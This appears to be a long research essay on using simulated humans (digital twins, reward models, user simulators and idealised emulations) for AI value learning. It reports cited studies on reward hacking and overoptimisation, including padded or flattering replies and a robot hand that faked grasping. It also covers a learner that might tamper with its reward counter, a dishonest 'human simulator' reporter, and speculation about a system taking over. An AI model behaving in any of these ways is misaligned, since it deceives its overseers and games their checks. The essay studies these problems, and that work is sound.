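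Ahn and colleagues tested whether people's answers are too erratic for anyone to predict them much better than language models do. They used data from 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people deviated from the average answer to each question was stable. Almost all of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do but likes coriander less. A person's earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of this question-specific variation, while the language model captured only about 10%.

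The average answer was also more accurate than the language model in all four datasets examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. The comparison is not quite fair, because the average is available only after real people have answered the question. Still, it shows that a high accuracy score is poor evidence that a simulation represents any particular person.

The twins did much better on questions about which policies people supported, a subject close to their values. The model captured about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences on ten of these questions, compared with less than 1% on 29 questions about other subjects. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the records lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. A simple statistical model captured about two to three times as much from the same records, but it had also learned from other people's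 answers to the questions.

This probably explains much of the contrast with Park's simulated participants. A life story covers work, religion and politics, as the General Social Survey does, whereas many of the new studies covered subjects that the twins' records barely touched. A long record of someone's life is therefore most useful to a value learner for questions close to what that person has already discussed.

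### Moral judgements and small changes of wording

Studies of moral judgement have found much higher figures. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Dillion and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and those of real people. In a later study by Dillion's group, people judged GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than an expert ethicist's.

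These results are a reasonable starting point for arguing that a good model of people could replace them. However, the correlation of 0.95 between average ratings concerns only the first of the three targets, and people may prefer a model's advice even when it differs from the answer they would have given. Schröder and colleagues also suspected that the model did well because text resembling the scenarios was common in its training data.

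They tested this by changing a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios, so that the meaning changed but the text looked almost the same. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People gave −2.94 to someone who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" and 0.48 to someone who did it "to shave him". GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90 and −3.82. People also approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated both campaigns at about 3.8.

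In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained a version of Llama, an open language model, on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They said that the resulting model, also called Centaur, could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 on the original scenarios but only 0.61 on the altered ones. Llama without the extra training reached 0.64, so training on millions of human responses made no visible difference on this test. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins and found it did worse than GPT, although they suggest that the older Llama model underneath, or the way they formatted the questions, might explain the result.

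The test with altered scenarios also has weaknesses. Some of the new versions are absurd, such as closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito". People may have misread others, since they gave a positive average rating to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. Schröder and colleagues used four models that are now old, and newer ones may well respond to the changed words. The result for rightfully convicted prisoners is harder to dismiss, because the wording is ordinary and any value learner would have to grasp the difference.

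*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any of the mechanisms that produce it. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct predictions and gets them, but value learning requires predictions about cases that nobody has recorded. A model of how people arrive at their judgements would give more reason to trust those predictions than a good fit to past experiments does.

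A language model that matches people's judgements may still not match their decisions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral decisions in healthcare, found that language models reliably simulated responses at some stages of people's thinking but deviated systematically on the consequential decisions.

### Missing opinions and exaggerated groups

A simulated population can have the right average and still misrepresent the people in it. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) compared three of the center's recent surveys of Americans with the answers of respondents' digital twins, built on Claude Opus 4.6. The surveys included 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 people with twins (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real results by an average of 12 percentage points.

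The question about abortion is a good example of a right average that hides a wrong spread.

| Abortion should be | Real Americans | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

The share of twins who wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases was within two percentage points of the real figure. But the twins' answers imply that nobody wants a complete ban, when about one American in nine does. Nearly half of the questions had at least one answer that none of the thousands of twins chose.

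Opinions that were common within a group were also almost universal among its twins. About 86% of simulated Democrats and Democratic leaners called billionaires bad for the country, compared with 45% of real ones. Among Republicans and Republican leaners, 95% of twins had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 58% of real people. Peng and colleagues found a related pattern in their own twins, whose answers were closer to those of a simulation given only demographic facts than to those of the people they represented.

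No single correction would fix this, because models can err in opposite directions. When Pew Research Center put some of the questions to two models, GPT-5.1 produced a public with more extreme opinions than real Americans hold, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced one that was too moderate. A developer who learned people's values from one model and checked them against the other would see that they disagreed, but would need to ask real people to settle it.

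Simulations also fit some populations better than others. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested four language models on two large surveys against a simple baseline that predicted each person's answers from their demographic group. On the American survey, the best model matched the baseline. On the World Values Survey, all four models were between 13.9 and 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. This is worrying for value learning because that survey was designed to measure values across cultures.

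Predictions for whole populations can be much better when researchers begin with real data. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a method in which a language model adjusts a conventional statistical estimate. For questions held out from surveys of a familiar kind, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. The figure was 5.1% for a statistical model alone and 5.6% when the researchers used the national result. The improvement is modest, and most of the accuracy comes from surveys of real people, but developers could use a method like this to estimate how opinions vary across a population.

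### Which failures have shrunk

Park and colleagues measured several of these distortions again with Claude Opus 5.5, first giving the model only demographic facts and then giving it the interview and other survey answers.

| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
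| Correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of effects in experiments, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Lean towards the choice that earns the most money | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

The richer information roughly halved the error in the first four rows. The simulated people had more varied opinions, and their other attitudes were less strictly tied to their politics. They also matched the real individual slightly more often than they matched a demographic stereotype. But none of the distortions disappeared, and the simulated people still reacted to experiments almost five times as strongly as real people.

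The improvement comes more from the information than from the newer model. With the interview alone, GPT-4o had a normalised accuracy of 85% and Claude Opus 5.5 about 87%. The older model reproduced the spread of answers better when both were given only demographic facts. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting how individuals differed from the average.

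Training models on human answers has had mixed results. Park and colleagues trained a model on participants' answers to the same kinds of questions, and it reduced the distortions further than Claude Opus 5.5 did. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on people's earlier answers and tested in new studies. The spread of its answers became more lifelike, rising from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but its ability to predict individuals fell by more than half.

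Excessive rationality is the one failure that has not shrunk at all. Simulated players favoured the choice that earned the most too strongly, and the interviews did not reduce this bias. Twins also answer factual questions correctly more often than real people do. Pew Research Center found that 98% of twins could identify a right guaranteed by the First Amendment to the US Constitution, compared with 52% of real Americans.

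This makes the interpretation problem worse. Today's simulated people make too few mistakes, so a system that learned about human error from them would tend to treat real people's mistakes as expressions of what they value. If someone misunderstood a pension form, for example, the system might infer that they wanted less money in retirement.

### Which target value learning needs

The three targets suit different tasks. A developer choosing how an assistant behaves before it has any information about its user needs to know what most people would accept. Averages may be enough for this, and language models already give useful estimates of them on familiar subjects. But Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average answer to a question was about as accurate as the average of ten randomly chosen people, so asking 100 real people would be much better for any single question that matters.

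A system that makes decisions for a whole population also needs the spread of people's ratings. Hibbard's actor, for example, is meant to give extra weight to people who are badly off. If half the population would rate a future at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1, a simulation that predicted 0.5 for everyone would get the average right but hide the people whom the design is supposed to protect.

An assistant that serves one person needs that person's own answer. Individual answers are the hardest to reproduce and the most important for value learning, because people live with decisions as individuals. If 90% of patients want to know a grim prognosis, a simulation that predicts yes for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong about every patient who would rather not know. The evidence supports using a simulated person to suggest what to ask the real one, or to make small guesses that she can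 easily correct, but not to answer for her on anything serious.

### Questions whose answers are already known

Researchers could calculate all these scores only because they had the real answers. A simulation that scores well on known questions may do worse on new ones, and some of the studies give an idea of how much worse.

Peng and colleagues tested whether their twins, like people, tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic version of the experiment, which was probably in the model's training data, but none in a newly designed version. The classic version alone would have suggested that the twins shared this human tendency.

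People can also change their minds after a model's training ends. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that 37% of Americans approved of President Trump's performance in January 2026 and 34% in April. Approval among the twins was 46% both times. Their answers did not reflect an earlier fall in his support among Republicans, and repeating the survey did not reveal it.

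The clearest measurement comes from Ahn and colleagues, who tested how well a model predicted people's deviations from the average answer. Other researchers had trained the model on 170 social science studies. It explained 7.6% of the variation in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies it had not seen. A small, older model with no such training explained 1.8% in the unseen studies.

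## What happens when AI systems are trained on simulated feedback

Developers already train AI systems on feedback from simulated humans. In RLHF, a reward model stands in for a human rater and scores the system's replies, most of which no one reads. Training moves the system towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including replies that the model overrates. Errors in simulated survey answers aren't reinforced in this way.

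### How a reward model stands in for its judges

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each reply a single number. Developers fit it to people's comparisons with a version of the standard choice model. If two replies have the scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(judge prefers reply 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A reply that scores 2 should therefore beat one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the judges' choices as closely as possible.

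The formula treats judges' mistakes as random. If judges regularly prefer a long reply to a better short one, the reward model learns to reward length, because nothing in the data marks those choices as mistakes. This is a common example of the interpretation problem in engineering practice.

### An experiment in which a model plays the human

To find out how far a system can safely be optimised to score well on a reward model, researchers would need new human judgements at every stage of its training, which would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of the human. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of replies and counted the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the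 preferred one. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold model. They then optimised a language model to score well on a proxy and used the gold model to grade the results.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to change the language model itself, so that it writes high-scoring replies more often.

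Either way, the system moves away from where it started. Gao and colleagues measured how far with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(new probability of a reply / old probability)

The average is taken over the replies that the optimised system gives. The divergence would be 0 if nothing had changed, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if the system always gave replies that had become ten times as likely. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of ten replies gives about 1.4.

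With *d* as the square root of this divergence, these formulas fitted the gold model's scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement over the starting system. α sets how quickly the replies improve at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The table below uses invented values to show the shape of the best-of-n curve, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for the gold score. The proxy score's curve bends much less, so the table gives it a β of 0.05.

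| Replies to choose from | Distance *d* | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.14 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.66 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α / 2β = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 replies. Beyond that point, the replies get worse while the proxy's score keeps rising, an effect called overoptimisation. A developer who watched only the proxy would think the replies were still improving.

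Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, then found that it also held for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Using larger proxies or training them on more comparisons reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Penalising the system for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

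The paper also includes the replies that a small proxy model picked for one question, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten replies, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, it picked a reply about a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole higher than the sponge, though hardly any person would. The experiment shows how one model's imitation of another breaks down when it is used to choose among many replies, but the gold model was itself an imperfect imitation of people.

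Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap and a second one, between what human judges choose and what they want. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. A reward model that perfectly predicted those judges' choices would have rewarded the same behavior.

### Why the true score falls

Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall by themselves. Suppose the proxy's score for each reply is the true score plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves. Then

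expected true score = proxy score × variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

with both scores measured from their averages. If the two variances are equal, a reply that the proxy puts 2 points above average is truly 1 point above average. The system gets half the improvement that the proxy promises, but a higher proxy score still means a better reply.

The true score falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the system's answers become less like those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons used to train the proxy. The proxy then learns to reward length, and the system writes answers far longer than any the judges saw. Gao and colleagues think such out-of-distribution failures cause most of the decline. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curves may not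 hold for systems that can.

Regularly collecting fresh human feedback on the system's latest replies should help, because the reward model can then be trained on replies like the ones it has to score. Under simplifying assumptions that Gao and colleagues did not test, splitting the same total distance *d* into *k* rounds, each with fresh feedback, adds β × d × ln k to the gold score. With β = 0.25, d = 4 and four rounds, this is about 1.4 points. Fresh feedback would not remove the shortfall caused by random noise.

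### Successors to the 2022 experiment

Gao's team worked with GPT-3 models, which are now very old, but later researchers have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged the replies, the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists padded answers, flattering agreement and invented reasoning among the ways systems raise their scores without improving.

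Optimising against an imperfect proxy can make the true score rise and then fall, but other patterns are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. Other errors can make the true score fall immediately, or fall and then recover. A developer therefore cannot rely on a general curve to find the safe stopping point and needs some measure of the true score.

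Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. They treat the replies' true scores as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

average gain ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a question. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M replies, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. If p is 1, a 500-fold increase in M, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling on improvement by about 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may do damage.

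Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew roughly as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Under both curves, gains slow sharply. But the theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons in advance, so the result does not rule out faster progress by a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers. The theory has not yet been tested on human preferences either, and this experiment, four years after the original, still used a model in place of people.

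### Feedback that a model writes from principles

The judges can also be simulated. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers trained a relatively harmless assistant without asking people to label any reply as harmful. People supplied a short list of principles, and a language model applied them. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network. The labelling model compares two possible replies and picks the one that better fits a principle about avoiding harm. Many such judgements then replace human comparisons in training.

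Written principles make the goal easier to inspect and change. A critic can read a page of principles but not 100,000 judgements, and a developer who wants a different standard can edit a sentence instead of paying for new labels. The researchers also wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it.

Human input remains in the principles and, less visibly, in the labelling model. A principle that favours the less harmful reply doesn't define harm, so the model relies on what it learned about harm in training, mostly from text that people wrote. The method therefore works to the extent that the model already understands harm roughly as people do. This is circular if the aim is to discover what people value, but less of a problem if the aim is to get a system to act on an understanding it already has.

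*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On three text generation tasks, people preferred the resulting systems at similar rates. AI feedback improved a system even when the labelling model was an exact copy of the system before training, which added no new evidence about people. A model can probably recognise a good reply more reliably than it can write one, and training uses that ability to improve the replies it writes.

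The same researchers got better results when the labelling model scored replies directly during training than when they first trained a reward model on its labels. That fits Gao's findings, since scoring directly removes one layer of imitation, the reward model's imitation of the labelling model.

This is good evidence that simulated judges can replace paid ones for ordinary writing tasks, where most people can see which reply is better, but it is weaker evidence about values. Two assistants can win equally often by pleasing different people, so equal win rates do not show whether the assistants would agree on questions about a dying patient or a disputed will.

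*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers a reply with the probability that a model does. How well this works depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how training handles any difference. The review reports that models now supply most of the feedback, but many systems keep some human supervision to anchor quality. It also describes recent work that uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of biased AI labels.

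### Simulated cooks meet real ones

A system can also practise with a simulated human as its partner. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that this matters more for cooperation than for competition. In their example of a competitive game, an AI system that expects perfect play plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the human blunders. In a cooperative game, it plans for 8 and gets 1, because it relied on the human to play well.

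The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. For each of five kitchens, they recorded between 12 and 17 games played by pairs of people. They used half of the recordings to build an imitation model as a training partner, and the other half to build a separate model for testing. These simulated cooks were crude and sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck cook move at random.

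Agents trained only with other AI agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but much worse with the test model. Agents trained with the imitation model did better with it. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with simulated humans scored higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

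The advantage was real but smaller than the simulation had suggested. Carroll and colleagues think this is because real people adapt. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data kept going one way round and colliding with their partner until the person gave way. People learned to work around such habits, which the simulated cooks could not do. The imitation model was also poor in two of the kitchens, and the agent trained with it gained little there.

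A poor model did more harm to another type of agent, which used the model of its partner to plan every move. This agent did well with an exact model but got stuck in loops with the imitation model, which was slightly wrong. So how accurate a simulated human needs to be depends partly on how heavily the AI system relies on it.

Everyone in these games wanted to serve as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the game and considered a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained by an existing method still added onions, producing mixed soups that were worth nothing. It had learned to cooperate with partners who had different skills, but not with partners who had different preferences.

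### A simulated builder in Minecraft

In Laidlaw and colleagues' building game, the assistant also has to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses its partner wants. It trained with one of the simulated players that combined planning with imitation of the 18 recorded sessions.

Standard reinforcement learning failed at this. Early in training, the assistant lost points because most of its guesses about where to put a block were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, but noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the player from building to do the work itself. Their solution, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the player's next moves, and a separate search program that uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

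With the simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by imitation built about 3% and saved the player almost no actions. Real people ranked the assistants in the same order, and they needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than when they built alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the other misplaced ones.

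The assistant learned what a broken block meant without being told, by training with a simulated player who broke blocks for the same reason real players do. This result strongly supports training with simulated humans, at least where the goal is as definite as a blueprint.

### Simulated users of chatbots

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested extending their method to language models. One model would play a person with a task, another would judge whether the assistant had completed it, and the assistant would have to work out the task from the conversation. Because the judge would know the task, the assistant would get no reward for fooling the simulated user.

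In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on what real people had typed to chatbots. Judges given the user's goal scored each conversation, and 283 people then compared the finished assistants.

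| Comparison | How often people preferred the first assistant |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing model, against no such training | 50.6% |
| Trained with the model of real users, against no such training | 58.1% |
| Trained with the model of real users, against the role-playing model | 57.3% |

Training with the role-playing model raised the assistant's scores with that simulator but had no measurable benefit for real people. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and well organised, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. In automated tests, a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, while a larger model of real users helped. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) cites another study in which simulators trained on human data produced better assistants than prompted simulators.

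The automated tests also overstated the improvement. On a benchmark that other models graded, the best assistant in the table beat the untrained one 68% of the time, ten percentage points more than when people judged.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how lifelike such simulators are. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulated customers gave all their details at once, and when the AI agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course, while people objected. The simulators made the tasks easier, so agents appeared more successful than they were with people. The simulators also rated the service too highly.

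Oddly, a small simulator built from real chatbot conversations, much like Suh's, scored only 62.0 on this index, below most of the general-purpose models listed by Zhou and colleagues. The studies used different tasks and model sizes, so their results do not contradict each other. But a simulator that resembles people on average may not teach an assistant the most about them, and only a test with real users can show which simulator does.

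### Practising on artificial agents

A more ambitious proposal is to teach a system the general skill of learning values before it interacts with any humans. Developers would fill a virtual world with artificial agents that have different goals, and reward the system for working out what each agent wants and helping the agent achieve it. After training with a wide enough variety of agents, the system should be able to do the same for a person. Supporters compare this to training a robotic hand in thousands of simulations with different physics, so that the real world becomes one more variation.

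Training on simulated agents lets developers check every answer, because they wrote the agents' goals. They can also judge the learner by the goals an agent had at the start, as in Hibbard's design, so the learner gains nothing by altering the agent. Mistakes would harm nobody as long as the agents were too simple to suffer.

The main objection is that people do not always pursue what they want, so the artificial agents would have to make mistakes too. If none of the agents had an addiction it wanted to escape, the learner might infer that the smoker enjoys smoking and likes to complain about it. If all of them did, it might infer that every smoker wants to quit. The developers' choice of agents would therefore contain a normative assumption, as the labels did in methods that learned about error from labelled examples.

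Transfer could also fail because the learner has the wrong goal. Suppose the virtual world stores each agent's satisfaction as a number in the computer's memory. A learner whose goal is to satisfy the agent and a learner whose goal is to make the number large will behave identically as long as neither can reach the memory. A more powerful system, outside the virtual world, might find ways to change the number directly, and its training record would not have shown which goal it had.

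Supporters can point out that people sympathise even with invented creatures whose needs differ from their own. This suggests that a general ability to care about others is possible, but it may not carry over to machines. The same caveat applies to Maxwell's point about people learning the values of animals.

The *Overcooked* results are a small piece of evidence on the question. Carroll and colleagues also tested agents trained with a varied population of other AI agents, and these did poorly with people too. The populations were small and all their members had the same goal, so this was far from a full test. Carroll and colleagues accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss. Even then, developers could find out whether it had worked only by testing the learner with real people, and they should do this before it is powerful enough for a failure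 to matter.

### Learning what a person would believe

All these methods reward a system for satisfying a judge, and a judge can be wrong about the facts. In their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how to get a system to report facts it has learned but its trainers cannot observe. They worried that training would produce a "human simulator", a system that answers questions by predicting what a person would believe.

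Suppose a robot looks after a house while its owner is away. She checks on the rug through a camera and trains the robot by comparing its answers to her questions with her own answers. The robot spills coffee on the rug, and a cushion falls over the stain. The robot's sensors detect the stain, but the owner sees a tidy room and records that the rug is clean.

The robot could learn to report the state of the rug or what its human trainer would conclude from the picture. If 990 of her 1,000 training labels are correct, an honest robot agrees with her 99% of the time, and a robot that perfectly simulates her agrees 100% of the time. Training that rewards agreement therefore favours the simulator, which differs from the honest robot only on the 10 cases she labelled wrongly.

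She could go home and lift the cushion, or install more cameras. Either would correct some of her labels, but the robot could then learn to predict what she would believe with more cameras. The problem is hardest when a system has learned something that no available check would reveal to a person.

A system would not necessarily learn the dishonest method. Predicting her beliefs takes extra work, because the robot has to model what she can see and what she would infer from it, whereas an honest answer requires only the state of the rug. But the robot may represent the rug in a form that is hard to translate into her words, and it has been trained to predict how she speaks. Which method is easier to learn probably varies between systems.

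A more accurate simulated human would not solve this problem. An exact copy of the owner, looking at the same picture, would also say that the rug is clean. If she values having a clean rug, and not just believing she has one, the copy's approval is the wrong thing to optimise, however accurately it predicts hers.

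## Letting simulated people reflect before they answer

A simulated person could answer under far better conditions than the real one. The copy of the robot's owner could look under the cushion, spend a year on a question the owner answered in a second, and start again if she decided she had gone wrong. This is the best argument for preferring a simulated human to a real one. A real patient choosing between two treatments may have a week to decide, while frightened and in pain. A simulation of her could study medicine for ten years, question people who had lived with each outcome, and argue with copies of herself before answering.

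Indirect normativity is an attempt to use this advantage. *Indirect normativity*, a 2022 entry in an online reference on effective altruism, describes the approach as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The approach suits the task of acting ethically because, as *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out, people do not even agree that they know how to do this themselves.

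### Christiano's proposal

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned this idea into a goal that a programmer could write down exactly. The steps are as follows:

1. Researchers record one person's brain in great detail. H is the simplest program that reproduces the recordings.
2. They specify an imaginary computer, T, that never runs out of time or memory. A mathematical definition is enough, such as a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.
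3. They define what happens when H uses T. She types commands and reads the results for as long as she likes.
4. When she has finished, she outputs a number, U, between 0 and 1. The AI system's goal is to make U as high as possible.

In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the forum discussion where he presented the proposal, Christiano expected that the simulated person would probably begin the third step by making herself an extremely pleasant place to work. She might then create colleagues by copying herself, adding emulations of other people, or simulating a world like Earth and finding them there. Together they could do the moral philosophy that nobody has time for now. Christiano thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave the philosophy to "someone on a more relaxed schedule".

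The system can raise U, even though a fixed calculation produces it, because the simulated people may include a copy of the system in that calculation. Suppose they watch what the copy does in a simulated world, then output 0.9 if it helps people and 0.1 if it harms them. The real system runs the same program as the copy, so if it decides to help, the copy helps too and U is 0.9. Christiano hoped this would let the simulated people control the system in detail, and even encourage it to replace itself with a better design. This works only if the system treats its own choice as determining what its copies do, and some theories of rational choice don't recommend that.

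### A goal that nobody computes

No real computer could run this calculation, but a quantity can be definite without anyone computing it. For example, the 10¹⁰⁰th prime number has a definite last digit, which nobody knows how to find. Anyone can still work out that it is 1, 3, 7 or 9, because any other last digit would make the number divisible by 2 or 5, and so has reason to refuse a bet that the digit is 4.

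Christiano wanted an AI system to reason about U in the same way. It could not know what H would conclude after 500 years, but it could be almost certain that she would not approve of torture. He argued that if the system can follow any reasoning that people can, it will avoid whatever they suspect U would count as bad.

This offers a way out of all three forms of the circle. Developers could avoid the order problem by giving the goal to a weak system that knows nothing about human values, because the goal would not change as the system learned more. They could avoid much of the checking problem because H's output is the goal by definition, so they have to check only that H matches the real person at the start. They could avoid the interpretation problem by letting the simulated smoker divide her own behaviour into wishes and mistakes, after she has read everything known about addiction and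 tried several years without the craving.

None of these solutions is complete. A system with a definite goal may do a lot of damage before it works out what that goal implies. One participant in the forum discussion worried that it would "eat the universe" to get enough computing power. Another replied that a system clever enough to take over the world for this purpose could probably see that it should do so without destroying anything. This is somewhat reassuring, but it again relies on the system understanding a good deal about human values early on.

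Treating the output as correct by definition also means that no later evidence can count against it, so the system will pursue it even if the developers designed the procedure badly. Someone also has to decide that a woman who has spent years without her craving speaks for the woman who still smokes. This is a normative assumption, though probably one of the easiest to accept.

Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not consider it an adequate solution. In the forum discussion he said that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise proposal lets people state their objections precisely. One commenter objected to the whole approach, comparing it to building a city on the moon to solve global warming. The comparison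 would be fair if anyone had to build the simulation first, but the proposal only requires defining the simulation, which takes no hardware.

### Picking out the right mind

Nick Bostrom discusses the proposal in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, describes H as the simplest system that would match high-resolution data about a real human. However, that system may not be a human.

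Christiano (2011) had already raised this difficulty in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If the universe follows simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces a brain recording may be one that simulates the entire universe and then points to the recording. Such a program would contain the woman but not isolate her, so we might not be able to use it to find out how she would respond to T.

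Worse, the program might contain another agent that has far more computing power and is simulating her. Suppose two programs both reproduce every recording made up to Monday. On Tuesday, when H first uses T, one program continues as the woman would, and the other produces whatever the hidden agent wants. Further recordings might never distinguish the two programs, because an agent that wanted to control the output would have good reason to match the recordings until H first used T.

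Christiano has argued elsewhere that the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify, since a model with small mistakes soon makes bad predictions and the data rule it out. This is a good reply to worries about accidental errors, but it does not help against an agent that makes no mistakes until it matters. Neuroscientists could avoid the problem by building an emulation from a map of the brain's parts instead of searching for the shortest program, but they would need the technology that the definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

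### Centuries in isolation

A commenter on the proposal imagined kidnapping someone, putting him in a box, and telling him to spend the rest of his life on a moral question with an obvious answer, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. He might become resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulation of him would feel the same.

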